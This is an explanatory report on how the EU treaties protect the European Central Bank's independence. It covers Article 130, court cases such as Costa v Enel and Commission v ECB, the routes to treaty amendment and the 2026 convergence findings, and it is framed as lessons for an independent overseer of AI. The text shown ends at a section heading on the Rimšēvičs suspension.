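# Treaty protection of European Central Bank independence, its court tests, and what it implies for an AI overseer

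## What is the European Central Bank, and why is its independence written into a treaty?

Governments sometimes set up a public body, give it real power and promise not to tell it how to use that power. They can write the promise into an ordinary statute, a constitution or a treaty with other states. Does the choice matter once a government says that security is at stake? This is now a practical question for people who want an independent overseer of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). AI overseers are too new to have much of a record, but the European Central Bank (ECB) has operated since 1998, through a debt crisis, a pandemic and a war on the eastern border of the European Union (EU). Its independence rests on the EU treaties, which the member states can change only if all of them agree.

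The ECB sets monetary policy for the countries that use the euro. It does this mostly by setting the interest rates at which commercial banks borrow from it and deposit money with it, which indirectly affects what households pay on their mortgages. The euro is used by 21 countries with 359 million inhabitants, according to *Leaders choose Spain's former central bank head as next European Central Bank*, an Associated Press report (McHugh and McNeil, 2026). The treaties make stable prices the bank's primary objective, which it takes to mean inflation of 2%. Inflation was 4% in late November 2026.

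### Who decides what

Every EU member state has a national central bank, such as the Banque de France or Germany's Bundesbank. Together with the ECB, these banks form the European System of Central Banks (ESCB). The ECB and the central banks of the euro countries form a smaller group called the Eurosystem. The European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016), or ESCB Statute, sets out the rules for all of them. Despite its name, the Statute is a protocol to the EU treaties and has the same legal rank, so no national parliament can repeal it.

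The Governing Council makes the ECB's main decisions, including the one on interest rates every six weeks. The ECB's *Governing Council* page lists 27 members: the 21 governors of the euro countries' national central banks and the six members of the Executive Board. Decisions need a simple majority, and the president breaks ties. The ESCB Statute limits the governors to 15 votes, which rotate among them. The five governors from the countries with the largest economies and banking sectors share four votes, and the other 16 share eleven. The head of the Bundesbank therefore has a vote 80% of the time, and the governor from Malta about 69%. A government that gained control of its governor would get at most one of the 21 votes held by the governors and the Executive Board.

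The Executive Board consists of the president, the vice-president and four others. It carries out the Governing Council's decisions and instructs the national central banks, which handle many of the operations. According to the ECB's *Independence* page, the bank has its own budget, separate from the EU's, and the euro countries' central banks supply its capital.

Politicians still choose the ECB's Executive Board. The European Council, where the heads of state or government meet, appoints its members by qualified majority, which does not require unanimity, after consulting the European Parliament and the Governing Council. Members serve a single eight-year term. Only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can force a member out early, and only at the request of the Governing Council or the Executive Board.

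On 26 November 2026 the leaders picked Pablo Hernández de Cos, a former governor of Spain's central bank, to succeed Christine Lagarde as president. Lagarde leaves on 7 February 2027, before her eight-year term ends, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Council seeks Hernández de Cos as ECB president in pivotal leadership* (2026). An earlier explainer, The Brussels Times' *Who will choose the next European Central Bank president?* (2026), noted that her early departure lets leaders choose before France's presidential election. McHugh and McNeil quote a bank analyst who expected heavily indebted governments to prefer a president inclined towards low interest rates. De Cos has that reputation, unlike his main rival, Klaas Knot of the Netherlands, who was known for the opposite inclination.

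Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) bans governments from instructing the bank, but they can still influence policy by choosing its president. This influence is fairly weak because they make the choice only once every eight years, and the president has just one vote, plus a casting vote in a tie. The president also cannot be reappointed, so has no need to please them to keep the job.

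### Why governments gave the power away

A government facing an election can gain from lower interest rates, because they increase borrowing, spending and hiring fairly soon, while much of the rise in prices comes later, perhaps after the vote. A government that can order its central bank to create money can also spend without raising taxes or persuading investors to lend.

In the speech *The rule of law as a constitutional pillar of European central banking*, ECB Executive Board member Elderson (2025) calls this problem time inconsistency, the economists' term for policymakers' tendency to put short-term gains ahead of long-term stability. A politician may sincerely promise low inflation and later find good reasons to break the promise. Workers and firms can see this coming. If they build the expected inflation into wages and prices, the country gets the inflation, possibly without the boom.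 Giving the decision to people who never stand for election makes the promise easier to believe.

Politicians are still tempted to use central banks to ease government debt. In the run-up to the French election, the candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon proposed that the Banque de France cancel the French government bonds it holds, or swap them for bonds that pay no interest and never fall due. KBC Bank's *ECB Independence Under Political Pressure* (2026) treats the two options as economically equivalent. A companion rule in Article 123 TFEU bans monetary financing, which means central banks may not lend to governments or buy debt directly from them. Governments therefore have to fund themselves through taxes or by borrowing from willing investors.

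Critics think the case for delegation has weakened. In the 2026 essay *The Monetary Interregnum*, Çınar traces that case partly to a belief that monetary policy is technical because in the long run it affects only prices, not output or jobs. But a rate rise that protects savers can put others out of work, so setting rates involves choosing who bears the loss. After the financial crisis of 2007, the ECB also bought vast amounts of government and company bonds, which raised share and house prices and so favoured people who already owned these assets. Çınar concludes that the justification for delegation has lost much of its force, while the legal framework has barely changed.

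This is a good objection to the idea that central bankers make no political choices. It is weaker against the argument about elections, because a finance minister faces the same temptation before a vote whether or not interest rates have winners and losers. More generally, a legal rule that is hard to change will outlast the agreement that produced it, and it will still bind people who come to think it mistaken.

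### Why a treaty

The member states created the ECB in the Maastricht Treaty, which they negotiated in 1990 and 1991 and signed in 1992. *Designing a Central Bank in the Run-Up to Maastricht*, by the historian Harold James, gives the fullest account of the bank's design among this report's sources. It draws on central bank archives and interviews. In 1988 and 1989, a committee led by Jacques Delors, then president of the European Commission, and dominated by central bankers sketched the route to a single currency. A standing committee of national central bank governors then drafted the new bank's rules.

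An independent central bank was controversial in France, which had a tradition of political control over the economy. Germany would not have accepted a text that left out independence. The central bank governors took the Bundesbank as their model, and the opening of their 1990 draft seemed to echo the 1957 German law that protected the Bundesbank's independence.

The German side, however, wanted stronger legal protection for the ECB than the Bundesbank had ever had. Any later German parliament could amend the 1957 Bundesbank law, however popular it was, while changing a treaty would take the consent of every state that had signed it. James reports that Bundesbank officials who had been sceptical of monetary union in the 1980s always explained their change of mind by saying that a law protected the Bundesbank, whereas an international treaty would protect the ECB. They also had a German precedent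 in the currency reform of 1948. An Allied military government, not a German legislature, had carried out the reform and set up the Bundesbank's forerunner, and many Germans came to feel that they were better off with money outside the reach of party politics.

A bank for a dozen countries needed a treaty anyway, but the negotiators chose to put the guarantee of independence in it when they could have left that to ordinary EU legislation. The governors also dropped a supervisory board the Delors committee had recommended, because they believed any political control would turn into pressure to inflate.

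This history can be read as central bankers writing rules that suited themselves. James thinks it was more the promotion of an idea than a bureaucracy capturing the process. The two readings are hard to tell apart from the central banks' own archives, and the governments did sign the treaty. The Bundesbank's negotiators did not think a text would be enough. They insisted that independence had to be a "lived reality" because they knew that practice can diverge from the law.

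### What entrenchment can supply

Entrenchment means placing a rule in a text that is harder to change than an ordinary law. A legislature can change an ordinary law by its normal procedure, often a bare majority. Changing a constitution usually requires more, such as a two-thirds majority or a referendum, but the decision stays within one country. A treaty binds several states, and a state that wants to change it ordinarily needs the others to agree. The ECB's independence is therefore very strongly entrenched. Çınar considers the bank far better insulated from elected institutions than any national central bank.

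But the word covers several protections, and they can come apart:

- **Difficulty of amendment** stops a government from rewriting the rule. It does nothing about a government that leaves the text alone and disobeys it.
- **A court that enforces the rule** deals with disobedience, provided that somebody can bring a case and that officials comply with the judgment.
- **A high cost of leaving** matters when a state can neither rewrite the rule nor defy the court, and thinks of walking out.

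A legislature can repeal a statute by majority vote at any time, even if excellent courts enforce it. Many treaties can be amended only unanimously, but they have no court and let any party withdraw after giving notice. The ECB's guarantee is unusual because it has all of these protections, which also makes it harder to tell which of them keeps the bank independent.

Leaving the euro would be hard largely because it is a currency. The plan for monetary union had the member states lock their exchange rates "finally and irrevocably", in James's summary, before a single currency replaced the old ones. A country that wanted its own monetary policy back would need a new currency. It would have to settle what happens to every wage, loan and pension agreed in euros, probably while depositors moved their savings abroad. The treaties contain a procedure for leaving the EU but none for giving up the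 euro alone. Even if they had one, most of the difficulty would remain. A body that issues no currency cannot count on a similar barrier to leaving.

### How a case reaches the Court of Justice

According to the EU treaties, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg has the final word on EU law. A case can reach the Court in two ways.

Direct actions begin in the EU's own courts, and the European Parliament's *Competences of the Court of Justice of the European Union* sets out the main kinds. The Commission can sue a member state that breaks EU law, and the Court can fine a state that ignores the judgment. Member states and EU institutions can ask the Court to annul an EU measure, or complain that an institution has failed to act. The consolidated TFEU (European Union, 2012) gives them two months to challenge a measure. It also lets the ECB sue to protect its own prerogatives, and lets the Governing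 Council take a national central bank to court for breaking the treaties. The ECB had never used that last power when Elderson spoke in June 2025.

Private citizens find it much harder to bring a case. In general they must show that a measure concerns them directly and individually, and according to *Fundamental Rights Complaints in the Preliminary Reference Procedure*, the Court reads this test so strictly that many people cannot go to it directly. An ordinary saver who thinks the ECB has exceeded its powers will usually have to start in a national court.

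A national court may refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling, and a court of last instance must. The Court of Justice answers the question, and the national court then decides the case. Challenges to the ECB's monetary policy have reached the Court of Justice this way. Elderson counts the ECB among the major central banks that people most often take to court, and describes most other major central banks as practically exempt from judicial review of their monetary policy.

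The classic example is a dispute over electricity bills. *Costa v Enel judgment* (Mańko, 2024) describes how Italy merged its electricity companies into a state enterprise, Enel, and how Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, refused to pay Enel's first bill and sued. The judge consulted only the Italian Constitutional Court, which held that a later Italian law prevails over an earlier treaty. When Costa sued again over a second bill, the judge also asked the Court of Justice, although the Italian government objected that the question was inadmissible.

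The Court ruled in July 1964 that a treaty rule with direct effect (one that individuals can rely on before national judges) prevails over any conflicting national law. Otherwise a state could exempt itself from any treaty rule it disliked by passing a law. The Court left the Italian judge to decide whether Italy had broken the rule on monopolies.

Lawyers call this principle the primacy of EU law, and it helps protect central banks from national lawmakers. If a parliament ordered its national central bank to finance the government's budget, the country's judges would have to set that law aside, even if it were valid under national procedures. In 1970 the Court went further and held that EU law also prevails over national constitutions.

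The member states have never written the primacy of EU law into the treaties. EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law*, the EU's official summary, traces it to the Court's case law and to a declaration that the governments attached to a later treaty. Gâlea (2026), in *Primacy of European Union Law*, argues that it rests on dialogue between courts, with national judges acting as judges of EU law, rather than on a hierarchy of norms. If so, enforcing the ECB's independence depends heavily on national judges' willingness to accept that primacy.

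Article 275 of the TFEU denies the Court jurisdiction over most of the EU's common foreign and security policy. The exceptions are sanctions on particular people or companies and disputes about where that policy ends and the EU's other powers begin. The Court does have jurisdiction over monetary policy, so a government should not be able to keep a dispute with the ECB out of court merely by calling it a security matter. An AI overseer whose work was closer to defence would find it harder to argue that its disputes belong in court.

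## What does Article 130 forbid, and how could it be changed?

The two sentences of Article 130 TFEU bar central bankers from accepting orders and politicians from trying to sway them.

In the European Union's consolidated text, the ban on orders covers the ECB, the national central banks and "any member of their decision-making bodies", so it binds individuals as well as institutions. A national governor on the Governing Council, for example, may not follow their finance minister's instructions on how to vote. The ESCB Statute repeats the ban and exempts countries outside the euro from some articles but not this one, so the central banks of Sweden and Poland must obey it too.

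None of these people may "seek or take instructions" from EU institutions, national governments or "any other body", a phrase wide enough to include a commercial bank, a political party or the US Treasury. A governor who asks the ministry for orders on interest rates breaks the rule even if nobody answers.

EU institutions and the member states' governments "undertake to respect this principle and not to seek to influence" the central bankers in their work. This undertaking covers more conduct than the ban on instructions, since influence is much broader than instruction and even a failed attempt counts. But it binds fewer people, because it does not mention foreign governments, private lobbyists or national parliaments, although Article 131 obliges each state to keep its laws compatible with the treaties. Mélenchon, as a candidate, does not breach Article 130 by campaigning to cancel the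 bonds that the Banque de France holds.

Article 130 does not define "influence". Read literally, it might bar a minister from telling a newspaper that interest rates are too high, though ministers do say such things. A more workable reading is that it forbids pressure on the ECB's decision-makers but allows public argument, although the two can be hard to tell apart.

The whole ban applies only when central bankers are "exercising the powers" and carrying out the tasks that the treaties and the ESCB Statute give them. National central banks may take on other work, such as consumer protection, unless the Governing Council finds by a two-thirds majority that it interferes with the ESCB's tasks. They do that work on their own responsibility, and Article 130 does not stop a government from directing it.

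Article 130 also sets no penalty and does not say what happens to a decision that a central bank took under orders. Anyone who wants to enforce it must use the general routes to the Court of Justice, such as a Commission action against the offending state, and must prove what happened, which may be difficult if the pressure came in a phone call.

Article 130 also makes no exception for war or emergency. This helps the bank, because a government cannot cite the article itself to justify interfering on security grounds.

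### The rules that support it

A government that cannot give orders might still threaten a central banker's job or the bank's budget. Other treaty rules deal with these threats.

Article 282(3) TFEU restates the ECB's independence more broadly. Under it, the bank is independent "in the exercise of its powers and in the management of its finances", and governments "shall respect that independence". Article 7 of the ESCB Statute copies Article 130 almost word for word. This repetition makes the guarantee harder to remove.

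Articles 11.2 and 11.4 of the Statute give members of the Executive Board single eight-year terms and let only the Court of Justice remove them. The Court can do so only if a member no longer meets the conditions for doing the job or has committed serious misconduct, so it cannot remove a member over unpopular interest rates. The British minister Angela Knight said in a 1996 parliamentary answer, published in UK Parliament's *European Central Bank*, that the Council of Ministers helps to appoint members but has no power to remove them. Governments cannot cut members' pay either, because the Governing Council sets it, on a proposal from a committee on which governments name half the members. National governors have similar protection against dismissal.

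The rules prevent governments from dismissing a Board member, but governments can still press one to resign. In June 2011 France and Italy were pressing Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, an Italian member, to leave. According to ForexLive, an ECB spokesperson replied that the Treaty laid down the eight-year term and that members decide "in full independence". Bini Smaghi nevertheless resigned under pressure, leaving at the end of that year, well before his term was up, and the French economist Benoît Cœuré joined the Board.

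The ECB's separate finances also protect it. No parliament votes on its budget, so none can threaten to cut it. The national central banks are its shareholders, and the European Union's ESCB Statute sets the size of each shareholding by a formula that gives equal weight to population and economic output. Up to a fifth of any profit can go into a reserve fund, and the shareholders get the rest. To cover a loss, the ECB can draw on the reserve fund and then, if the Governing Council agrees, on the national central banks' income from monetary policy. Outside auditors, whom the Governing Council recommends and the Council of Ministers approves, have full access to the accounts. The EU's Court of Auditors may examine only how efficiently the ECB is managed.

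Article 123 TFEU, the ban on monetary financing, covers a case that Article 130 does not. A central bank that freely decided to fund its government would not breach Article 130, because it would be taking no instructions. Article 123 bars the ECB and the national central banks from giving overdrafts or any other credit to EU bodies, central, regional or local governments, or public undertakings, and from buying debt directly from them. State-owned banks are an exception and may borrow from the central bank on the same terms as private ones.

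The word "directly" matters because the Statute also lets central banks buy and sell securities in the financial markets. A central bank may therefore buy a government bond from an investor who bought it from the government the week before. The central question in two later cases, Gauweiler and Weiss, was whether very large purchases of this kind get round the ban.

Article 123 also gives a central banker a good answer to a minister. "The treaty forbids it" leaves less room for argument than "I would rather not", because neither the banker nor the minister can change the treaty.

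### What stays open to politics

Appointments are the most obvious way for governments to influence the ECB. Before the European Council picks the bank's president, the euro countries' governments agree on a recommendation. It needs the support of 72% of those countries, representing at least 65% of the euro area's population (The Brussels Times, *ECB succession race begins as euro area nominates two for top role*, 2026). With 21 countries, 16 must agree, so any six can block a candidate.

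Governments can also bargain over several seats at once. By mid-September 2026, weeks before Lagarde gave notice, they were negotiating a "grand package" of three top posts, according to The Irish Times' *European capitals in talks over who will succeed Christine Lagarde at ECB* (2026). Along with de Cos, the leaders put forward Laurence Boone and Markus Brunnermeier, who would replace the Board members Isabel Schnabel and Philip Lane. According to The Brussels Times, Schnabel plans to step down on 3 January 2027, and Lane's term ends on 31 May. If all three candidates are confirmed, half the Executive Board will change within five months. Eight-year terms are meant to limit what any one set of leaders can do, and early departures weaken that limit. The three newcomers would still have only three of the 21 votes on the Governing Council.

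Article 284 TFEU also lets the president of the Council of Ministers and a member of the Commission take part in the Governing Council's meetings without a vote. The president of the Council of Ministers may submit a motion for discussion, which the Governing Council is free to reject. The ECB must report every year to the European Parliament, whose committees may question the ECB's president and the other Board members. The questioning can embarrass them, but the committees cannot give them instructions.

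Under Article 127(6), the EU's governments can also give the ECB specific tasks in banking supervision if the Council of Ministers agrees unanimously. Çınar argues that the ECB's independence has come under strain partly because its duties have grown to include banking supervision and a role in the debt crisis rescue programmes. Each new duty adds decisions that someone has a political reason to care about.

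The largest power governments have kept is over exchange rates. Under Article 219 TFEU, the Council of Ministers can sign a formal agreement that ties the euro to currencies outside the EU, such as the dollar. A central bank defending a fixed exchange rate loses much of its freedom over interest rates. If investors sold euros, the ECB would have to buy them or raise rates until the selling stopped, whatever the domestic economy needed. Denmark, which keeps its own currency, has a commitment of this sort towards the euro. The ECB's *Foreign exchange operations* lists the rates at which intervention becomes compulsory, about 7.29 and 7.63 kroner to the euro.

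The Council of Ministers needs unanimity for such an agreement, and it must consult the ECB unless the ECB itself made the recommendation. If there is no agreement, the Council can issue "general orientations" for exchange-rate policy without unanimity. Under the treaty, these orientations must not prejudice price stability. A formal agreement requires only an "endeavour to reach a consensus" consistent with price stability, which sounds weaker. The ECB interprets the stricter limit as applying to both procedures.

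Nobody has tested that reading, because the Council has never used either power. In an early resolution, reproduced on vLex, the European Council said that ministers should issue orientations only in exceptional circumstances, such as a clear misalignment of the euro, and should always respect the central banks' independence. Still, Article 219 gives governments a lawful way to constrain monetary policy without amending Article 130.

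### The anti-fraud office and the limits of independence

The ECB soon tested the limits of its independence. In 1999 the EU set up an anti-fraud office, known by its French initials OLAF, inside the Commission. A regulation let OLAF's investigators enter the premises of any body established by the treaties without warning, inspect its accounts and copy its documents. That October the ECB adopted its own scheme, under which its internal audit department would investigate fraud at the bank and a committee of three outsiders would oversee the department.

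The Commission asked the Court of Justice to annul the ECB's decision, with support from the Netherlands, the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers. The Court decided the case, Commission v ECB (C-11/00), in its *Judgment of the Court of 10 July 2003* (2003).

The ECB argued that its independence covered everything it did under the treaties, including how it organised its offices and staff. It said an OLAF investigation, or even the threat of one, could put pressure on the people who set interest rates. OLAF belonged to the Commission, which paid for it and controlled its staff's careers. The bank conceded that the chance of such pressure was "extremely small", but said that even the appearance of Commission influence could damage confidence because financial markets are sensitive.

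The Commission answered that the bank's independence was functional, meaning that it protected the tasks the treaties had assigned to the bank but did not exempt the bank from other rules.

The Court largely agreed with the Commission. It accepted that the treaty was clearly meant to make the ECB independent, and that the article now numbered 130 shields the bank from political pressure so that it can do its job. But this did not separate the bank from the European Community, the EU's legal order at the time, or exempt it from every Community rule. The Court noted that members of the Commission have a very similar guarantee, and nobody thinks that guarantee puts them above the law. The treaties also subject the ECB to judicial review and let lawmakers amend parts of its Statute.

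The ECB then had to show how anti-fraud investigations would hinder its tasks, but it could not. OLAF's director could not take instructions from the Commission and could open a case only on sufficiently serious suspicions. Investigators needed a written authority that named the subject of the investigation. The bank could also write its own rules for how OLAF worked on its premises and protect sensitive information, but it had to prove each restriction necessary. The Court annulled the ECB's scheme. The European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, had tried much the same thing and lost on the same day, according to a Court of Justice press release (2003).

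Three weeks later the bank accepted the ruling against it and promised to adapt its procedures. In *Judgement of the European Court of Justice on OLAF case* (2003), the ECB also welcomed the passage on the treaty drafters' intention to make it independent.

I would not read too much into the case as a test of strength, because nobody was trying to change monetary policy.

 

The regulation dealt with fraud and applied to every EU body. A law aimed at the ECB alone, or one that let investigators question the reasons for an interest-rate decision, would be much easier for the bank to challenge. But under the judgment, the bank must name the task that a rule obstructs rather than just appeal to its independence in general.

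### Three ways to change the rules

Article 48 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* sets out the procedures for amending the treaties. Under ordinary revision, a national government, the European Parliament or the Commission proposes a change, and the European Council decides by simple majority whether to examine it. If it does, it normally calls a Convention of national and European parliamentarians, heads of government and the Commission. The Convention agrees on recommendations by consensus. The European Council can skip the Convention for a small change if the European Parliament consents. The governments then settle the final text by common accord, and every member state must ratify it under its own constitution.

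Even starting this process can be hard. After a citizens' conference produced 49 proposals in 2022, the European Parliament had to repeat its call for treaty change, and it asked for a Convention, in a resolution published on EUR-Lex. If four-fifths of the states have ratified an amendment after two years and others have had difficulty ratifying it, the European Council takes up the matter, but Article 48 does not let it overrule the states that have not ratified.

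Simplified revision does not require a Convention or a conference of governments. The European Council adopts the change unanimously after consulting the European Parliament and the Commission, and every member state must then approve it. This procedure can amend only Part Three of the TFEU, which covers the EU's internal policies, and it cannot give the EU new powers. Under both procedures, the ECB must be consulted on institutional changes in monetary matters but cannot veto them. Both also require the member states to agree unanimously, according to EUR-Lex's *Revision of EU treaties*.

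The third route does not require unanimity. Article 129(3) TFEU lists parts of the ESCB Statute that the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers can amend as they would an ordinary EU law, with a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. Either the ECB or the Commission must start the process, and the other must be consulted.

| Provision | Subject | Location | Easiest route on paper |
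|---|---|---|---|
| Article 130 TFEU | Ban on instructions and influence | TFEU, Part Three | Simplified revision |
| Article 123 TFEU | Ban on monetary financing | TFEU, Part Three | Simplified revision |
| Article 282(3) TFEU | Independent powers and finances | TFEU, Part Six | Ordinary revision |
| Article 7, ESCB Statute | Copy of Article 130 | Protocol | Ordinary revision |
| Articles 11.2 and 11.4, ESCB Statute | Board terms and removal | Protocol | Ordinary revision |
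| Article 21.1, ESCB Statute | Copy of Article 123 | Protocol | Ordinary revision |
| Article 18, ESCB Statute | Market operations and lending to banks | Protocol | Ordinary EU legislation |

Article 130 is in Part Three, so the simplified revision procedure seems to cover it. But the provisions that duplicate it are outside Part Three. If leaders used the simplified procedure to allow instructions in an emergency, Article 282(3) would still require them to respect the bank's independence, and Article 7 of the Statute would still ban instructions.

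The Court of Justice would probably object too. In its 2012 Pringle judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-370/12, Pringle*, the Court held that it can check whether a simplified revision stays within its limits. Ten governments had argued that it had limited or no power to do so. A simplified revision must concern only Part Three and must not require amending any other part of the treaties. On this reasoning, removing the ECB's independence would take ordinary revision, though no one has tried it.

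Article 123, which bans central bank lending to governments, may be a little easier to change by simplified revision than Article 130. The ban is repeated only in Article 21.1 of the Statute, which opens with "In accordance with Article 123", so a government's lawyers could argue that changing the original also changes the copy. Article 7 of the Statute refers back to Article 130 in the same way, but Article 282(3) also protects the bank's independence and doesn't depend on Article 130. Governments that wanted central bank loans in an emergency might therefore try simplified revision of Article 123, though they would still need every state to agree.

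The rules listed in Article 129(3) are less protected. They include those on market operations, minimum reserves, payment systems and staff, but not the guarantee of independence, the Board's terms or the lending ban. Lawmakers could in principle narrow the bank's policy tools by changing the listed rules, without the consent of every state and over the bank's objections. The bank could then argue in court that the change made its treaty tasks impossible, but after the anti-fraud case it would have to prove it.

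The same route can also widen the bank's powers. In 2015 the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, considered whether the ECB could regulate the systems that clear securities trades. EU Monitor quotes the court as saying that if the bank thought it needed this power, it should ask lawmakers to amend Article 22 of the Statute.

### How long an amendment takes

The euro debt crisis led to a treaty change made through simplified revision. On 28 and 29 October 2010, EU leaders agreed that they needed a permanent rescue mechanism and a limited treaty change to go with it. Belgium submitted the proposal on 16 December. The Commission, the ECB and the European Parliament gave their opinions, and the European Council adopted the decision on 25 March 2011, 99 days after the proposal.

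The new paragraph, Article 136(3) TFEU, was two sentences long. It confirmed that the euro countries could set up a mechanism to protect the euro area's stability, with strict conditions on any aid. The paragraph was due to take effect on 1 January 2013 if every state had approved it by then, but the last approval came late and it took effect on 1 May 2013. The process took two and a half years, even though the text was short, every government supported it, and a crisis was threatening the currency.

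In February 2012, before the amendment took effect, the euro countries signed a separate treaty creating the European Stability Mechanism, a fund that could lend up to €500 billion. Thomas Pringle, a member of the Irish parliament, challenged both the amendment and the new treaty. The Irish Supreme Court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld the amendment and ruled that states could ratify the treaty without waiting for the amendment to take effect.

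Governments that need to act quickly can therefore make agreements outside the EU treaties, as long as those agreements do not contradict the treaties. They could create a rescue fund this way because the Court found nothing in the treaties that forbade it. But a side agreement that let finance ministers instruct the ECB would violate Article 130.

### What unanimity is worth

Unanimity is a strong barrier because all 27 member states must agree. If each state agrees to an amendment with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is *p*²⁷.

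If each state is 95% likely to agree, the chance of unanimity is about 25%. At 99% it is about 76%, and at 90% it falls to 6%. For an even chance, each state would need to be about 97.5% likely to agree. With only the 12 states that signed the Maastricht Treaty, the same 95% likelihood would have given a 54% chance, so enlargement has made the guarantee much harder to remove.

These figures assume that the states decide independently, which they would not do in a shared emergency. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a crisis so frightening that every state agrees, and that without the crisis each state is 90% likely to agree. Each state's overall likelihood of agreeing is still 95%, but the chance of unanimity is now about 53%, more than double the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the crisis. The probabilities are invented, but in general, the more the same fear moves every government,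 the closer the protection from 27 vetoes comes to that of a single veto.

The debt crisis fits this pattern, since all 27 states approved Article 136(3). But that amendment was easier to accept because it took nothing away from anyone. States asked to give up the ECB's independence would have more to lose, and even a frightened government might refuse or demand something in return.

The unanimity requirement therefore protects the treaty best when one government, or a group of governments, has a problem that the others do not share. A heavily indebted country that wants cheap loans from its central bank will struggle to persuade 26 others. The requirement offers less protection when a security threat alarms every government, although even then ratification could take longer than the emergency.

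## How are national central banks protected from their own governments?

A government that wants lower interest rates can pressure its own national central bank more easily than it can pressure the ECB. The national parliament writes the bank's law, national politicians choose its governor, and the country's police can arrest the governor. In a euro country, the governor also helps set interest rates for the whole currency area. Article 131 TFEU limits what the national law may contain, and Article 14.2 of the ESCB Statute protects the governor's job.

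### What Article 131 asks of national law

Article 131 requires each member state to ensure that its legislation, including the statutes of its central bank, is compatible with the treaties and the ESCB Statute. The ECB's *Convergence Report, June 2026* (2026) explains this requirement in detail. The ECB must write such a report at least every two years on the countries that have committed to adopting the euro but have not yet done so.

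The ECB reads "compatible" as allowing some differences, so national central banks can keep their own structures and extra duties. But a state must change a conflicting rule, rather than leave it in force and rely on the primacy of EU law to override it. Primacy helps only once somebody has gone to court, and a governor who gets a letter from the finance ministry citing a national law may well comply before the matter reaches a judge.

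Governments must also consult the ECB on draft laws in its field, which lets it object before a parliament votes. The ECB may consider how the state applies a law as well as how the law is worded. It is particularly concerned about signs of pressure on a central bank's decision-makers.

### How Article 14.2 protects a governor

Article 14.2 sets a minimum term of five years for governors. States may set a longer term, as Latvia did with six years, but a compulsory retirement age may not cut the five years short. Unlike members of the ECB's Executive Board, governors can be eligible for a second term, so those who want one still have a reason to please the government.

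A state may dismiss its central bank governor only if the governor no longer fulfils the conditions required for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. The same grounds apply to members of the Executive Board, but the procedure protects governors much less, because a state can remove its governor without first asking the Court of Justice, and the governor can only challenge the dismissal in court afterwards.

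Either the governor or the ECB's Governing Council can bring the case, normally within two months of the decision's publication or notification. The Governing Council's right to sue is useful if the governor is in custody or does not want to contest the dismissal. National law cannot settle what counts as serious misconduct, because the ECB treats the grounds for dismissal as concepts of EU law, which the Court of Justice interprets. The protection starts at appointment, even before the new governor takes up the post.

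Article 14.2 mentions only governors. The ECB thinks deputies and other decision-makers should have the same security under Article 130, but they would have to challenge a dismissal in their national courts, which is a much weaker protection in a country whose judges have lost their own independence.

### Four kinds of independence

In November 1995 the ECB's forerunner, the European Monetary Institute, drew up a list of features that an independent central bank should have. The ECB still uses this list, and divides central bank independence into functional, institutional, personal and financial independence.

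Functional independence concerns the bank's goal. National law must clearly make price stability the primary objective, and the ECB writes that independence is justified only if that objective comes first. A bank with several equal goals would have to choose between them, and politicians would have a good claim to make that choice.

Institutional independence protects a national central bank's decisions on ESCB tasks. Nobody outside the bank may have a right to approve, suspend, annul or delay these decisions, and only independent courts may review whether they are lawful. Outsiders may not vote in the bank's decision-making bodies, even if their votes would never change the result. The law may not oblige the bank to consult a ministry before deciding, but it may require the bank to exchange views with politicians, provided this does not interfere with the decision-makers' independence.

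Article 14.2 is the core of personal independence, which also covers pay and conflicts of interest. If a parliament changes the pay of the bank's decision-makers, the change should in principle apply only to people appointed later. Otherwise lawmakers could punish a governor for raising interest rates without dismissing them.

Financial independence means that the bank has enough money of its own to do its job. If losses push its net equity (its assets minus its debts) below the capital fixed in its statutes, the state must top it up within a reasonable time. Profits may go to the treasury only after the bank has covered past losses and set aside what it needs. A government also may not move the bank's gold to the state's balance sheet, which the ECB would regard as a way to evade the ban on monetary financing.

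### What the ECB found in June 2026

The 2026 report, published on 24 June, covers Czechia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden. None of them has fully compatible laws (ECB, 2026). The table gives one defect in each country's laws.

| Country | Rule the ECB objects to | Kind of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | If the lower house rejects the bank's annual financial report, the bank must submit a new one that meets the house's requirements | Institutional |
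| Hungary | Members of the rate-setting council who fail to declare their wealth may not work, and lose their pay, until they do | Personal |
| Poland | The law caps staff pay at 60% of the governor's salary, with no procedure for agreeing exceptions with the bank | Financial |
| Romania | The bank pays 80% of its net revenue to the state every month, before anyone knows the year's result | Financial |
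| Sweden | Parliament must approve how the bank specifies its price stability objective | Institutional |

A wealth declaration is reasonable to ask of a central banker, but the ECB objects to the penalty, which in effect removes someone from office temporarily on a ground that Article 14.2 does not contain. The Romanian payments could become a loan to the government. If the bank made profits until June and losses after that, the state would hold money it had to return until the year's accounts were settled. In Poland, a special court called the State Tribunal can remove the governor for violating the constitution or a law. The ECB wants this clarified, because breaking a law is not necessarily serious misconduct.

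Other defects are omissions. Czech law prohibits the central bank from taking instructions but does not prohibit the government from trying to influence it, and Romanian law has the same gap. The ECB also wants Hungary to change the spelling "euró" to "euro" in its laws.

Hungary also provides the closest example to a security-driven override. In December 2024 it adopted a law on the resilience of critical entities, meaning organisations that provide essential services, and applied it to the central bank. Government bodies could approve or reject the bank's resilience plan, order stress tests, inspect the bank and fine it. The ECB concluded that this fundamentally restricted the bank's freedom to decide how to prepare for emergencies. Parliament then exempted the bank from that supervision for certain services from 1 January 2026, although the law and its implementing decree still don't match.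 The case shows how an ordinary law about preparedness can put an independent body under ministerial supervision, even when the law doesn't affect interest rates and there is no stated dispute over monetary policy.

The reports have little force on their own. The ECB's comments on Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden largely repeat those of 2024, and Sweden was supposed to have compatible laws by 1 June 1998. An unfavourable finding counts against a country that applies to join the euro, but that matters little to a government in no hurry to join. Countries that join are no longer reviewed. Denmark, which has an opt-out from the euro, must also respect Article 130 but was last assessed in 1998.

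Most of the findings are also about what a law would permit. The ECB does not, for example, accuse the Czech parliament of having used its power over the financial report to change monetary policy. The best evidence of how the protection works when a state acts against a governor comes from Latvia.

### The suspension of Ilmārs Rimšēvičs

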